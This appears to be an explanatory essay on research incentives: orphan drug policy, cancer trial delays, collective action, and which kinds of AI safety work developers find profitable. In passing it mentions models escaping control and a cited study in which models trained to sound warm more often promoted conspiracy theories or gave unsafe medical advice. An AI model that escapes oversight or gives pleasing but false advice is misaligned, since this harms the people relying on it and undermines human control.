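Prevention also earns more than a cure if the people at highest risk are willing to pay proportionately less to avoid the harm, since everyone then values the vaccine equally. If people differ only in income, neither product has an advantage. Sellers can sometimes charge more for treating severe cases. One hospital paid 35 to 240 times more for intravenous drugs, which sicker patients need, than for the same drugs as pills.

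### Why government purchase is only a partial remedy

A government could buy the vaccine for everyone, so the company would not have to set one price for people with different risks. But if the two sides negotiate after the company has paid for the research, the price depends on what the company could earn without a deal.

In the example, without a government deal the company would sell the prevention to the ten high-risk people for a total of $1,000 and leave out the other 90, whose protection is worth $900. A government purchase that covers everyone adds that $900, and if the company and the government split it evenly, the company gets $1,450. The cure still earns $1,900 because it already reaches everyone who needs it. Government purchase halves the gap, but a company that expects this outcome may still choose the cure.

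The company would do worse if its alternative were to charge everyone $10. No value would then be wasted, so there would be nothing to split, and the company would get only $1,000. A buyer can avoid this problem by committing to an appropriate price before the research begins, which is the idea behind advance market commitments.

### Benefits that take years to show

Proving that a prevention works can also take much longer. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, examine this using clinical trials for cancer. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a company funded the one in patients with advanced cancer, which took 3 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute funded the one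 in patients with early cancer, which took 18 years.

Long trials also make a drug less valuable to society, because patients have to wait for it. To find the distortion, Budish and colleagues compare the period in which the company earns monopoly profits with the drug's whole useful life. Let δ be the weight society gives each year relative to the year before, allowing for both interest and the chance that something better replaces the drug. For a company that gives future years the same weight as society does, the patent covers this share of the drug's useful life:

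1 − δ^(years of patent left when sales begin)

If δ is 0.95, the patent covers 58% of the drug's useful life after a 3-year trial and 10% after an 18-year trial. (These figures leave out the extension of up to five years that American law gives some drugs.) The share falls further if managers care too little about distant profits.

Budish and colleagues compared the number of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates, because researchers in most trials must wait to see whether patients live longer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. There were about 6,000 for cancer that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated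 with 8.7% fewer trials.

By itself, this pattern could mean that early cancers are harder to study or that their patients want new drugs less. Blood cancers provide a check because regulators accept blood counts as evidence that a drug works, so trials need not wait for deaths. Among blood cancers, the number of trials does not fall as survival rises. Blood cancers with low survival rates, where using blood counts saves little time, had about as many trials as other cancers with similar rates, which suggests that blood cancers are not simply easier to study.

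Publicly funded research also favours quick results, but less strongly. When survival is 10 points higher, the number of publicly funded trials falls by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials falls by a further 4.4%. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years were publicly funded. The sponsor is unknown for about half of all trials, so the comparison is less certain. Budish and colleagues cannot tell how much of the extra decline in private trials comes from patents and how much from impatient managers.

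They roughly estimate that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delay in proving benefits, a loss worth $89bn at $100,000 per year of life. The six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer all relied on either publicly funded trials or a shortcut like the blood counts.

### Safety work sold before harm occurs

Kremer and Snyder think their analysis applies to many markets outside medicine. In AI, a monitoring tool that a business buys before anything goes wrong resembles a vaccine, and emergency help after an accident resembles a cure. Whether the tool earns less than the emergency help depends on several conditions.

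For a cure to earn more than a prevention of equal value, buyers must differ in risk and the seller must be unable to charge each one according to its risk. This might be true of thousands of businesses using AI in ways the seller cannot observe. It is less true of a handful of large developers, because a seller can inspect their systems and negotiate a separate contract with each. Even at a single price, a seller with five customers could earn at least a fifth of the tool's total value to them.

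If buyers all face similar odds of an accident but the damage varies widely, and they learn only afterwards how much they suffer, AI accidents are more like polio, and prevention is easier to sell. If the damage is beyond repair, there is no cure to sell and so none to draw research away from prevention. Even then, the seller of the preventive tool may capture too little of its value to cover the cost, as with the vaccine that nobody developed.

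The findings on cancer trials are relevant if it takes years to show that a safety method works, as it might if the accidents it prevents are rare. The part of the argument about patents applies only to methods that need patents to keep out imitators, but impatience could affect any company. A good test score could serve the same purpose as a blood count by predicting safety before the accident record is long enough to show it. But developers might improve the score without preventing accidents. Cancer researchers have the same worry about PSA, a protein whose blood level tends to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive, because a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer.

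In Kremer and Snyder's model, only potential customers are harmed. Harm to other people creates a separate problem. Suppose that in the population where everyone has a 19% risk, each case also does $100 of harm to somebody outside the market. The vaccine is then worth $3,800 to society but still earns $1,900, even though the seller captures everything its customers would pay. Knowing each buyer's exact risk would not increase these earnings. The $80m safety method in the earlier example has the same problem, because most of its benefit goes to the public.

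## Why do some small groups win research money?

People with a rare disease may each have a lot at stake but together spend too little to repay the cost of developing a new drug. They can seek research money from governments and donors instead, but usually only if they organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why organising is easier for some groups than for others.

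### Why small groups organise more easily

Olson disputed economists' frequent assumption that people with a common interest would act together to advance it. He argued that whatever a group wins is a public good for its members. His summary of the argument, *collective action* (2008), uses the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports of their crop. If they get it, every farmer can charge more, including those who paid no dues to the farmers' organisation. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore pays nothing, even though all the farmers would be better off if everyone paid.

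Group size matters because it determines each member's share of the benefit. Suppose a law would be worth $10m in total to a group whose members share the benefit equally, and $2m of lobbying would get it passed.

| Members | Gain to each | Who would pay for the lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | $5m | Either would gain by paying the whole $2m |
| **10** | $1m | Nobody would pay alone, but all would gain by paying $200,000 each |
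| **1 million** | $10 | All would gain by paying $2 each, but no single $2 affects the result |

Ten companies can bargain with each other because each can see whether the others are paying and can threaten to withdraw. In a group of a million people, nobody would notice if one person stopped paying, so that threat wouldn't work.

Groups whose members have unequal stakes may find it even easier, because one member may gain enough to pay for everything, as the developer in the earlier example would for a $15m safety method. Olson finds that the largest members of military alliances and cartels tend to bear more than their share of the costs, which he calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

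Large groups can organise too, but they need what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A trade union may make membership a condition of employment. A medical association may offer its members journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives, and Olson observed that in every major country most of them did not belong to an organisation that worked for their common interest.

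Olson's small groups are much smaller than most groups of patients. A disease that affects 100,000 people is rare, but by his reasoning a group that large should have trouble organising. Drug companies fit the theory better. Still, patients have some advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that some members of a group may gain enough to act even if everyone else rides free, and a few hundred determined families could do this. Olson thought that social pressure could hold together a small group, or a large federation of small groups, and many rare-disease charities belong to federations. People also give time and money to help a sick child, or strangers, without calculating their own return, and a theory about self-interest leaves this out.

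Whether a group gets what it wants also depends on who would bear the cost. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated or diffuse. The table uses his names for the categories but adds medical examples.

| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest-group politics: makers of brand-name and generic drugs fight over the length of patents | Client politics: companies that study rare diseases get a tax credit |
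| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: the public gets cheaper drugs at the industry's expense | Majoritarian politics: taxes pay for general medical research |

Client politics favours the organised group most, because each person who pays loses too little to object. Entrepreneurial politics is difficult because the companies that would lose have a strong reason to fight. The policy therefore usually needs a politician or campaigner who can rouse a public that would otherwise take little notice.

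### Disease groups and the American research budget

According to the Hoover Institution, the economist Gary Becker argued that the American government, which was then spending $12bn a year on medical research, gave priority to the diseases with the best-organised advocacy groups. Two later studies of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes most of this money, partly support his claim.

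In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that research funding rose more for those with more non-profit organisations and more spending on lobbying. Each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with another $25,000 of research money the following year. The patient group MEAction quotes this finding in *Research* (2018), as part of an appeal for donations. The true return may be lower, because something else, such as a scientific advance, could both encourage patients to lobby and persuade the NIH to spend more.

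Large stakes were not enough for a group to succeed. In a press release quoted by Healio (2012), Best said that lung cancer and liver disease lose out because of stigma. Pancreatic cancer loses out because many patients die too soon to campaign.

A group that wins money does not necessarily take it from other patients. In a later book chapter, *Budget Battles* (2019), Best found that disease lobbying rarely became a contest over a fixed sum, and that campaigns were most successful when the whole NIH budget was growing. Medical research did, however, win out over other federal programmes, including some that would have redistributed more to the poor. Successful lobbying may therefore have taken some money from people outside medicine.

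In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied how lobbying worked across 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*. Lobbying for a disease made Congress more likely to urge the NIH to support research on it, in the reports that accompany spending bills. These requests are called soft earmarks. The NIH seemed to respond by inviting proposals on the disease, while grants for projects that scientists had come up with on their own did not change.

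Less than a third of NIH grants come from the special invitations, which limits what lobbying can achieve. NYU Stern estimates that lobbying and earmarks account for 3 to 15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

Hegde and Sampat also doubt that the effect is necessarily harmful. Groups lobbied more for diseases that did more damage, and lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding when the science was promising. Lobbyists may therefore have been giving Congress useful information. But the study compares rare diseases only with each other, so it cannot show whether rare diseases as a whole receive too much or too little money compared with common ones.

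### Large stakes and small markets

Drug companies have a different reason to neglect rare diseases. NBER's *The Economics of Drug Development* explains that the cost of developing a drug depends little on how many people will use it, so companies struggle to profit from drugs that greatly help very few patients. Trials can even cost more when patients are hard to find.

Before 1983, this left many patients with no treatment. A congressional survey found that companies had marketed only 10 drugs for rare diseases in the previous decade (Yin, 2006, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*). Some companies already had drugs that might have helped, but had set them aside because they could not patent them or because trials would have cost too much for the likely sales. These became known as orphan drugs. Patient groups and doctors lobbied hard for a remedy, and Congress passed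 the Orphan Drug Act in 1983.

At first, the Act covered any drug whose maker could not reasonably expect to recover its costs from American sales. That definition matched the economic problem, but companies found it difficult and expensive to prove that a drug would be unprofitable, and few tried. In 1984 Congress switched to a simpler test, and the Act now covers drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) reports that government inspectors later called this number "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

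The Act offers two main benefits:

- **A tax credit.** Companies could originally subtract 50% of the cost of clinical trials from their tax bill. Congress cut this to 25% in 2017.
- **Seven years of market exclusivity.** From the date of approval, no competitor may sell the same drug for the same rare disease. This runs alongside any patents, so it matters most when the patents are weak or about to expire.

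The credit is push funding, which pays for research effort in advance. Exclusivity is pull funding, because a company benefits from it only once it has a drug to sell.

An invented example shows which drugs a credit can bring to market. Yin cites an estimate that a new drug costs $800m to develop, about two thirds of it for human trials. A 50% credit on the trials is then worth about $267m and reduces the cost to about $533m. The example assumes that patients take the drug for ten years, and it leaves out interest and manufacturing costs.

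| Patients | Revenue at $10,000 a year each | Profitable without the credit? | Profitable with the 50% credit? | Revenue at $100,000 a year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000** | $200m | No | No | $2bn |
| **6,000** | $600m | No | Yes | $6bn |
| **10,000** | $1bn | Yes | Yes | $10bn |

At the lower price, the credit turns a loss into a profit only for the drug with 6,000 patients. The drug with 2,000 patients still loses money, and the maker of the drug with 10,000 patients gets a subsidy it did not need. At the higher price, all three drugs are profitable without the credit. Critics and defenders of the Act disagree mainly about how many real drugs belong in each group.

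### What the Act achieved

American regulators approved 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015, compared with 10 in the decade before the Act. The increase has lasted. In 2025, 23 of the 46 new drugs approved by the main drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had orphan status, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Bagley and colleagues note that half of all approved orphan drugs were the first of their kind, a much higher share than among other drugs.

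These totals do not show how much of the increase the Act caused, because genetics and cancer research advanced over the same decades and companies could charge higher prices. To separate the effect of the Act, Yin counted new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and 148 uncommon diseases above the threshold. New trials for the rare diseases rose from 16 in 1983 to 38 in 1984, the year the threshold took effect, while those for the other diseases fell from 24 to 22. Yin estimates that over the whole period the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for rare diseases by 68%.

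The diseases with the fewest patients gained least. For those with under 100,000 patients, the number of new trials about doubled in the first three years, and then most of the gain disappeared. Yin's explanation is that companies finished the drugs they had set aside and then had little reason to start more. Diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients had a larger increase, which lasted. When Yin compared this group with diseases just above the threshold, new trials nearly tripled. (The paper gives an increase of 83%, but the formula beside it comes to 183%.)

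That result depends on only nine diseases, and a formal test could not rule out that both groups of rare diseases gained equally. But it fits the economics, because, as Yin (2008) points out in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, a tax credit lowers a company's costs without changing its revenue, so it does less for drugs that would sell very little.

Another comparison suggests that the Act had a real effect. Six diseases, including AIDS, grew past 200,000 patients during these years and so lost their orphan status. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases.

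More trials do not always mean that more patients get treatment. Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, compared diseases on either side of the threshold and found no significant jump in prescriptions. One possible reason is that the Act also lets companies charge higher prices, which may stop some patients from getting the drugs.

### Turning common diseases into rare ones

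A company can also qualify for the credit by testing its drug on only part of a common disease. Parkinson's disease is too common to count as rare, but its late stages affect few enough people to qualify. Once regulators approve a drug for the small group, doctors may prescribe it to anyone, although the company may not advertise these other uses. Yin uses the term "balkanization" for dividing a disease in this way to collect the subsidy.

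By 2003, about 40% of the drugs with orphan status were for parts of a longer-established disease. Dividing diseases this way could be good medicine, since some drugs work only in patients with a particular mutation. Yin therefore looked for patterns that better medicine would not explain. A company gains nothing by dividing a disease that is already rare, and gains most when the disease is slightly too common to qualify. For a very common disease, the credit is worth less than the sales the company loses by not being able to advertise.

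Trials followed this pattern. The share of trials devoted to qualifying subgroups rose steeply for diseases with around 200,000 patients and fell again for those with more than 500,000. When the six growing diseases lost their orphan status, trials for their subgroups almost quadrupled. Drugs for subgroups of common diseases were also prescribed much more often than other orphan drugs with the same official number of patients, and were less likely to contain a new active ingredient. But one test, a direct comparison of rare and common diseases before and after the Act, showed no significant difference in how often companies divided them.

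Yin concludes that about 25% of the trials the Act generated were artificial subdivisions. Ten percentage points were trials that companies would have run anyway under another name. The other 15 were additional trials, but for drugs whose real markets were too large to deserve the subsidy. By the same method, Yin estimates that about 60 of the 240 orphan drugs then on the market came from artificial subdivision and another 60 were better-targeted drugs for genuine subgroups.

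The two are still hard to tell apart. The FDA's 2025 list of orphan drugs includes treatments for two genetic types of non-small cell lung cancer, a common disease. Each treatment attacks a specific mutation, so these may well be better-targeted drugs. They qualify for the same benefits as a drug for a disease that has always been rare.

### Does the Act pay for drugs that would exist anyway?

When Congress passed the Act, few people expected drugs for rare diseases to make much money. By 2015 the median orphan drug in the United States cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Orphan drugs accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs from 1995 to 2005 and 20.6% from 2006 to 2016, according to Bagley and colleagues. Their figures come from one large insurer's pharmacy claims and leave out manufacturers' rebates and most drugs given in hospital, so the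 national shares could be different.

Companies can charge so much partly because patients often have no other treatment. Patients also attract sympathy and have well-organised advocates, which makes it politically difficult for an insurer to refuse to pay. The small number of patients, which was the original reason for the subsidy, also helps to keep prices high, because even a very expensive drug adds little to an insurer's total costs when few people use it.

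Orphan drugs also face weak competition. Only 27% of those in the data had a generic competitor, against 50% of other drugs, because a small market may not be profitable for a second manufacturer. A company can earn a lot from very few patients. Kalydeco, a cystic fibrosis drug, brought in $700m in 2016, though it treats a mutation found in only 4 to 5% of patients with a disease that affects about 30,000 Americans.

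Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without the Act, but they conclude that it increasingly rewards companies for drugs they would have developed anyway. The tax credit cost the government about $2.3bn in 2017, and any of that money that went to such drugs paid for no additional research.

Their study of the arthritis drug Humira, the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017, shows that the results can be mixed. Humira was first approved for a common form of arthritis and later for four orphan uses. Spending on patients with a rare childhood arthritis and on children with Crohn's disease hardly changed after Humira was approved for them, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it. After Humira was approved for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending on those patients rose from $1.75m to more than $10m a year in the insurer's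 data. This suggests that doctors or insurers learned something new from the trials, but the company might have run them without the Act.

Miller and Lanthier, two FDA researchers, defend the Act. In *Investigating the landscape of US orphan product approvals* (2018), they counted 667 orphan approvals from 1983 to 2017. About half were for new drugs and 39% for additional uses of existing ones. Additional uses grew from 19% of approvals in the 1980s to 47% in the 2010s, but the number of new drugs also rose. Miller and Lanthier argue that approving an existing drug for a new use is valuable because it gives doctors evidence on safety and dosage and makes insurers more likely to pay.

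They also found that about two thirds of orphan approvals received priority review, which the FDA gives to drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. This share stayed the same from decade to decade, so the growing number of approvals does not seem to have lowered their medical value.

This is a good answer to the claim that orphan drugs have become trivial. It does not answer Bagley and colleagues, because a company might have developed an excellent drug even without a subsidy. Miller and Lanthier say they cannot tell which additional uses are real innovations and which only extend a product line. The industry's main reply is that much work remains, since more than 90% of rare diseases still have no approved therapy, according to its trade association, PhRMA, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*.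 That is a strong argument for supporting research on those diseases, but a weaker one for a subsidy that helps most in larger markets.

### The 2025 exemption from price negotiation

The most recent dispute concerns Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act required the government to negotiate the prices of some of the drugs that cost Medicare the most. This is close to Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, since taxpayers and patients would save money at the expense of a few companies. The companies failed to stop it despite spending $372m on lobbying, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Small Provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Reveals the GOP's Next* (2025).

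The 2022 law exempted a drug from negotiation if its only approved use was for a single rare disease. Companies objected that this discouraged them from testing the drug on a second rare disease, because success would end the exemption. Some patient groups were worried about this too. A tax and budget law passed in July 2025 made two changes, which KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) describes:

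- A drug is now exempt however many rare diseases it treats, as long as it has no approval for a common one.
- If an orphan drug later wins approval for a common disease, the waiting period before negotiation starts only then. The wait is 7 years for conventional drugs and 11 for biologics, which come from living cells.

The objection about a second rare disease is reasonable, and the wider exemption deals with it. The delayed waiting period is harder to justify, because it helps drugs that already have large markets. The cancer drug Keytruda was on the market for 13 months as an orphan drug before its approval for a common lung cancer. Those months no longer count, so the earliest date for a negotiated price moved from 2028 to 2029. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6bn on Keytruda in 2023.

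The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, first put the cost of the changes at $4.9bn over ten years. It raised this to $8.8bn in October 2025, after including the cancer drugs Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex. The cost could range from $6.7bn to $10.9bn, depending on how Medicare treats different versions of these drugs. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) describes the result as an unintended windfall for the three companies that make the drugs.

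The changes cost $880m a year, or less than $3 for each American. Few voters will ever hear of them, but $880m is worth a great deal to three companies. Some patients lose much more than $3. Medicare's first round of negotiations produced an average discount of 22%. The same discount on Keytruda would cut a patient's share of the cost by about $3,300 a year, although most patients have additional insurance that covers some of this.

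Congress considered several of the industry's proposals to weaken the negotiation programme in 2025, and only this one was in the final law. One case cannot show why it succeeded, but it may have helped that the benefits could be presented as going to people with rare diseases, or that the original exemption had a real flaw. By November 2025, senators had introduced a bill to remove the delay and limit the wider exemption to drugs that cost Medicare less than $400m a year, according to Public Citizen's *Hundreds of Lobbyists Hired to Undermine Drug Price Negotiations* (2025).

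### Concentrated benefits without a market

Orphan drugs support the claim that research favours value someone can capture, but they are evidence against the idea that concentrated benefits are enough to attract research money. Few patients have more at stake than those with a fatal disease that affects a few thousand people. Yet companies ignored many of these patients until prices and subsidies made treating their diseases profitable, and the Orphan Drug Act did least for the smallest groups. This fits the evidence that companies develop more new drugs for larger markets.

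Patients' ability to organise explains why the subsidy was created, and may also explain why it has changed so slowly. The threshold of 200,000 patients has stayed the same since 1984, although the economics of rare diseases has changed almost completely. Companies and patients would notice any cut immediately, while each taxpayer would save very little. But Congress halved the tax credit in 2017, so organised groups do not always get their way.

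This evidence does not prove that rare diseases now get too much research, because the studies of the Act do not compare the health gained from the last dollar spent on rare diseases with the gain from the last dollar spent on common ones. There is also no clear evidence that the Act took research away from other patients. If companies had moved trials from common diseases to rare ones, Yin's estimate of the Act's effect would be too high. But new trials for the more common diseases in the study also rose, from 22 in 1984 to 91 in 1994.

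The leading AI developers have large stakes in AI safety, and there are few enough of them to lobby together against rules that would cost them money. The public is harder to organise than even patients are, because patients can find one another after a diagnosis, whereas nobody knows in advance who the victims of an AI accident will be. If governments subsidised AI safety research as they do orphan drugs, developers would have the same reason as drug companies to relabel work they had already planned.

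## Which AI safety work pays for the company that does it?

In the invented example of a safety method worth $80m, the developer that made it gained $20m, and the rest of the value went to rivals and the public. The developer's share varies widely with the kind of safety work. Customers pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so research on mistakes may earn back its full cost, while research that protects people who aren't customers may earn nothing.

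### Sorting safety work by who gains

| Safety work | Who gains most | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliability and obedience:** the model gets things right and does what its user asks | The buyer | Higher prices and more sales |
| **Misuse safeguards:** the model refuses to help with fraud or weapons | The criminals' potential victims | Fewer lawsuits and scandals |
| **Protection of third parties:** the model treats job applicants fairly when an employer uses it to choose between them | People affected by someone else's use | Little, unless those people can sue or attract publicity |
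| **Prevention of catastrophe:** the model does not escape control or help to cause mass deaths | Everyone | Its own survival |

One technique can serve several of these purposes. The training that teaches a model to avoid toxic language can also teach it not to give unqualified advice or assist with crimes. But the purposes can conflict, because a perfectly obedient model would obey a fraudster, and a customer who pays for obedience may find refusals annoying.

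### Whose goals should a system serve?

Researchers use the word alignment for getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that this leaves open which people. They distinguish two meanings:

- **Direct alignment:** the system pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others.
- **Social alignment:** the system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

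In one of their examples, Ted develops software to screen job applications. He leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias, but the software learns to use names and addresses instead, so its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. He finds out that it greatly increases political polarisation, but carries on. Mark got what he wanted, so this is a failure of social alignment only.

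Korinek and Balwit also imagine a Mark who is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and the harm are the same as before, but now direct alignment has failed too. An operator's willingness to pay to fix a harm therefore depends on whether they mind it. Ted has his own reason to pay for better software, even though most of the benefit goes to job applicants, while the Mark who carries on would need somebody to make him pay.

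The two kinds of alignment differ in how they treat externalities. Social alignment requires a system's benefits and harms to balance as society would choose. It allows some harm to outsiders, since a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having.

Public-interest alignment is the work needed to get from direct to social alignment. Most of it belongs in the table's row on third parties, who may include people using the system. For example, a shopper tricked by a store's chatbot into buying something uses the system, but the store operates it. Social alignment also includes preventing a catastrophe, and Korinek and Balwit cite avoiding human extinction as a goal that almost everyone shares. Catastrophe prevention has its own row because the developer would be among the victims.

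Korinek and Balwit expect a system's creator to concentrate on direct alignment, while social alignment "may be an afterthought". Operators may not look for harm to others, because they have little to gain from finding it.

Public-interest alignment also lacks a customer who can say what the work should achieve. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a few basic conditions and always give society a complete and consistent ranking, unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit conclude that developers can align a system only with choices that are widely agreed on, such as saving lives. For everything else, somebody has to settle what the public wants before researchers can build it, a step that a company can skip when it works for a paying customer.

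### A model of who pays for fewer accidents

Even when buyers want safety, it is not obvious how much they will get. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The language model might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear all the costs of such accidents, because the developer does not fully control how they use its model.

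The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency negotiates its own fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, which determines prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses its training knowing how it will affect the fees and the agencies' own training.

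An agency's cost for each booking is:

c = a + b/s^β

Here, a is what a booking would cost with a perfectly trained model, and b/s^β is the average cost of accidents per booking, where s is the amount of useful safety data and b measures how much accidents cost the agency when there is little data. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. If β is 1 and accidents cost $2 a booking, doubling the data cuts that cost to $1, and doubling the data again cuts it to 50 cents, so each further saving of the same size takes more data than the last.

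The useful data comes from both the developer and the agency:

s = k + n^ρ

The agency collects k examples and the developer collects n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general examples fit the agency's business less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 from the agency.

An agency keeps adding data until the next example costs more than it saves. If it collects any data of its own, it ends up with:

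s = (β × b × A/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The cost of one example is λ, and A measures how much the agency's profit rises when its cost per booking falls.

### Why competing businesses may buy more safety than suits their industry

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more. Some of the extra sales come from people who would otherwise not have booked, and others are taken from rival agencies. These are worth as much to the agency as any other sales, but they add nothing to the industry's total profits.

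The size of this effect depends on the number of agencies and the similarity of their services, which Tsoy measures on a scale from 0 to 1. With five agencies and a similarity of 0.5, his formulas imply that $4 of every $7 an agency gains by cutting its costs comes from its rivals. If all five cut their costs, the gains from rivals cancel out.

The table shows the formulas' results for five agencies, with β = 1. Amounts in each row are scaled so that 100 is the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

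| Similarity of the agencies' services | Best for industry profit | What the agencies choose | Best for profits and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 100 | 120 | 138 |
| **0.5** | 100 | 153 | 158 |
| **0.8** | 100 | 191 | 176 |

In every row, the agencies choose more safety data than would maximise their combined profit. Customers gain from this because lower costs lead to lower prices. When the agencies are very similar, they choose more than would be best for agencies and customers combined. But the last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so the best amount for society may be higher than it shows.

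But more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces each agency's profits, and an agency that sells less gains less from making each sale safer. In Tsoy's model, adding agencies lowers the amount of safety data at which each one stops collecting.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's safety training helps every agency. Suppose some extra training would cost the developer $30,000 and save each of five agencies $10,000 on training of its own. The developer and the agencies together would be $20,000 better off. But the developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates the fees, and it gets only a share of what the agencies save. If it has half the bargaining power, it can raise its fees by $25,000 in total. It would lose $5,000, so it does not do the training.

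The agencies would gladly pay the missing $5,000 between them, but they have no chance to because each negotiates separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. It resembles the free riding among developers in the earlier example, but here it occurs among the developer's customers.

In this case the result is waste, not extra accidents. The agencies do the training themselves and pay $50,000 for what the developer could have done for $30,000. The danger is greater when the agencies do no training, because safety then depends entirely on the developer. But agencies competing for customers will pay more for a safer model, and some of that money reaches the developer. The developer may therefore do too little or too much training by the industry's standards.

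Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each use of the model. A fee for each use discourages the agencies from using the model, so it raises less money than a subscription.

All these results are theoretical and use no data from real companies. Tsoy assumes a single developer and identical agencies, though he finds similar results when the developer is liable for accidents. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors, which become predictably rarer as training data grows. Travel agencies can collect thousands of examples of bad advice about cancellations, but nobody can do this for catastrophes.

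In the formulas, b includes only what accidents cost the business itself, not what they cost others. If a business bears a tenth of the harm and β is 1, it collects about a third as much safety data as one that bears all of it, and has about three times as many accidents.

### The case that markets supply safety

A developer with millions of customers has good reason to make its AI models safe. One improvement benefits every customer, so even a small increase in what each will pay can cover the cost of a lot of research. In Tsoy's model, the developer's return on safety training grows with the number of businesses it supplies. If it supplies enough of them, it may do so much safety training that the businesses don't need to do any themselves.

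Developers also face pressure to behave ethically, which has little to do with the quality of their product. Korinek and Balwit note that employees, consumers and shareholders press companies to avoid conduct they consider unethical, and that many AI companies have adopted codes of ethics or set up ethics teams.

Some companies have done more safety work than their customers required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Few customers would have noticed if these safeguards were missing. That year, 12 companies also published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

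A catastrophe would also harm the developer. Trout cites 2025 figures in which investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and Anthropic at about 30 times. Most of such a company's value depends on future sales, and a disaster that turned the public or governments against AI could destroy it. A bad enough disaster could kill the company's owners and staff along with everybody else. On this view, preventing a catastrophe benefits the developer as well as the public, so no subsidy is needed.

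This argument is strong for faults that customers notice. It also suggests that developers may gain something from work that mainly benefits strangers, but it gives no reason to think they gain enough to pay for all the work worth doing.

### Harms that customers do not notice or do not suffer

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If a chatbot leaves each of ten million people $5 worse off, few will notice and nobody will sue. If children who rely on AI fail to learn important skills, the harm may take years to appear, and the managers responsible may have left by then.

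Even serious AI accidents can be hard to trace. Responsibility may be divided among the developer, the company that built an application on its model, the business that used the application and the person who typed the request. Outsiders also know little about the design choices that might have prevented the accident. This weakens the threat of lawsuits. It also weakens the effect of reputation, because customers do not know whom to avoid.

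The market can neglect harm to outsiders even when that harm is concentrated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of someone without her consent. She suffers a great deal, perhaps immediately, but the customer is the person who made the images. A developer that blocks such images protects her but loses a sale, so it has little financial reason to block them unless the law or public anger would make the sale unprofitable.

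Even customers who would pay for safety may not get it, because they cannot always tell when a model is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of more reliable models. Customers comparing the scores would not have noticed the problem, and some might even have preferred the warmer model.

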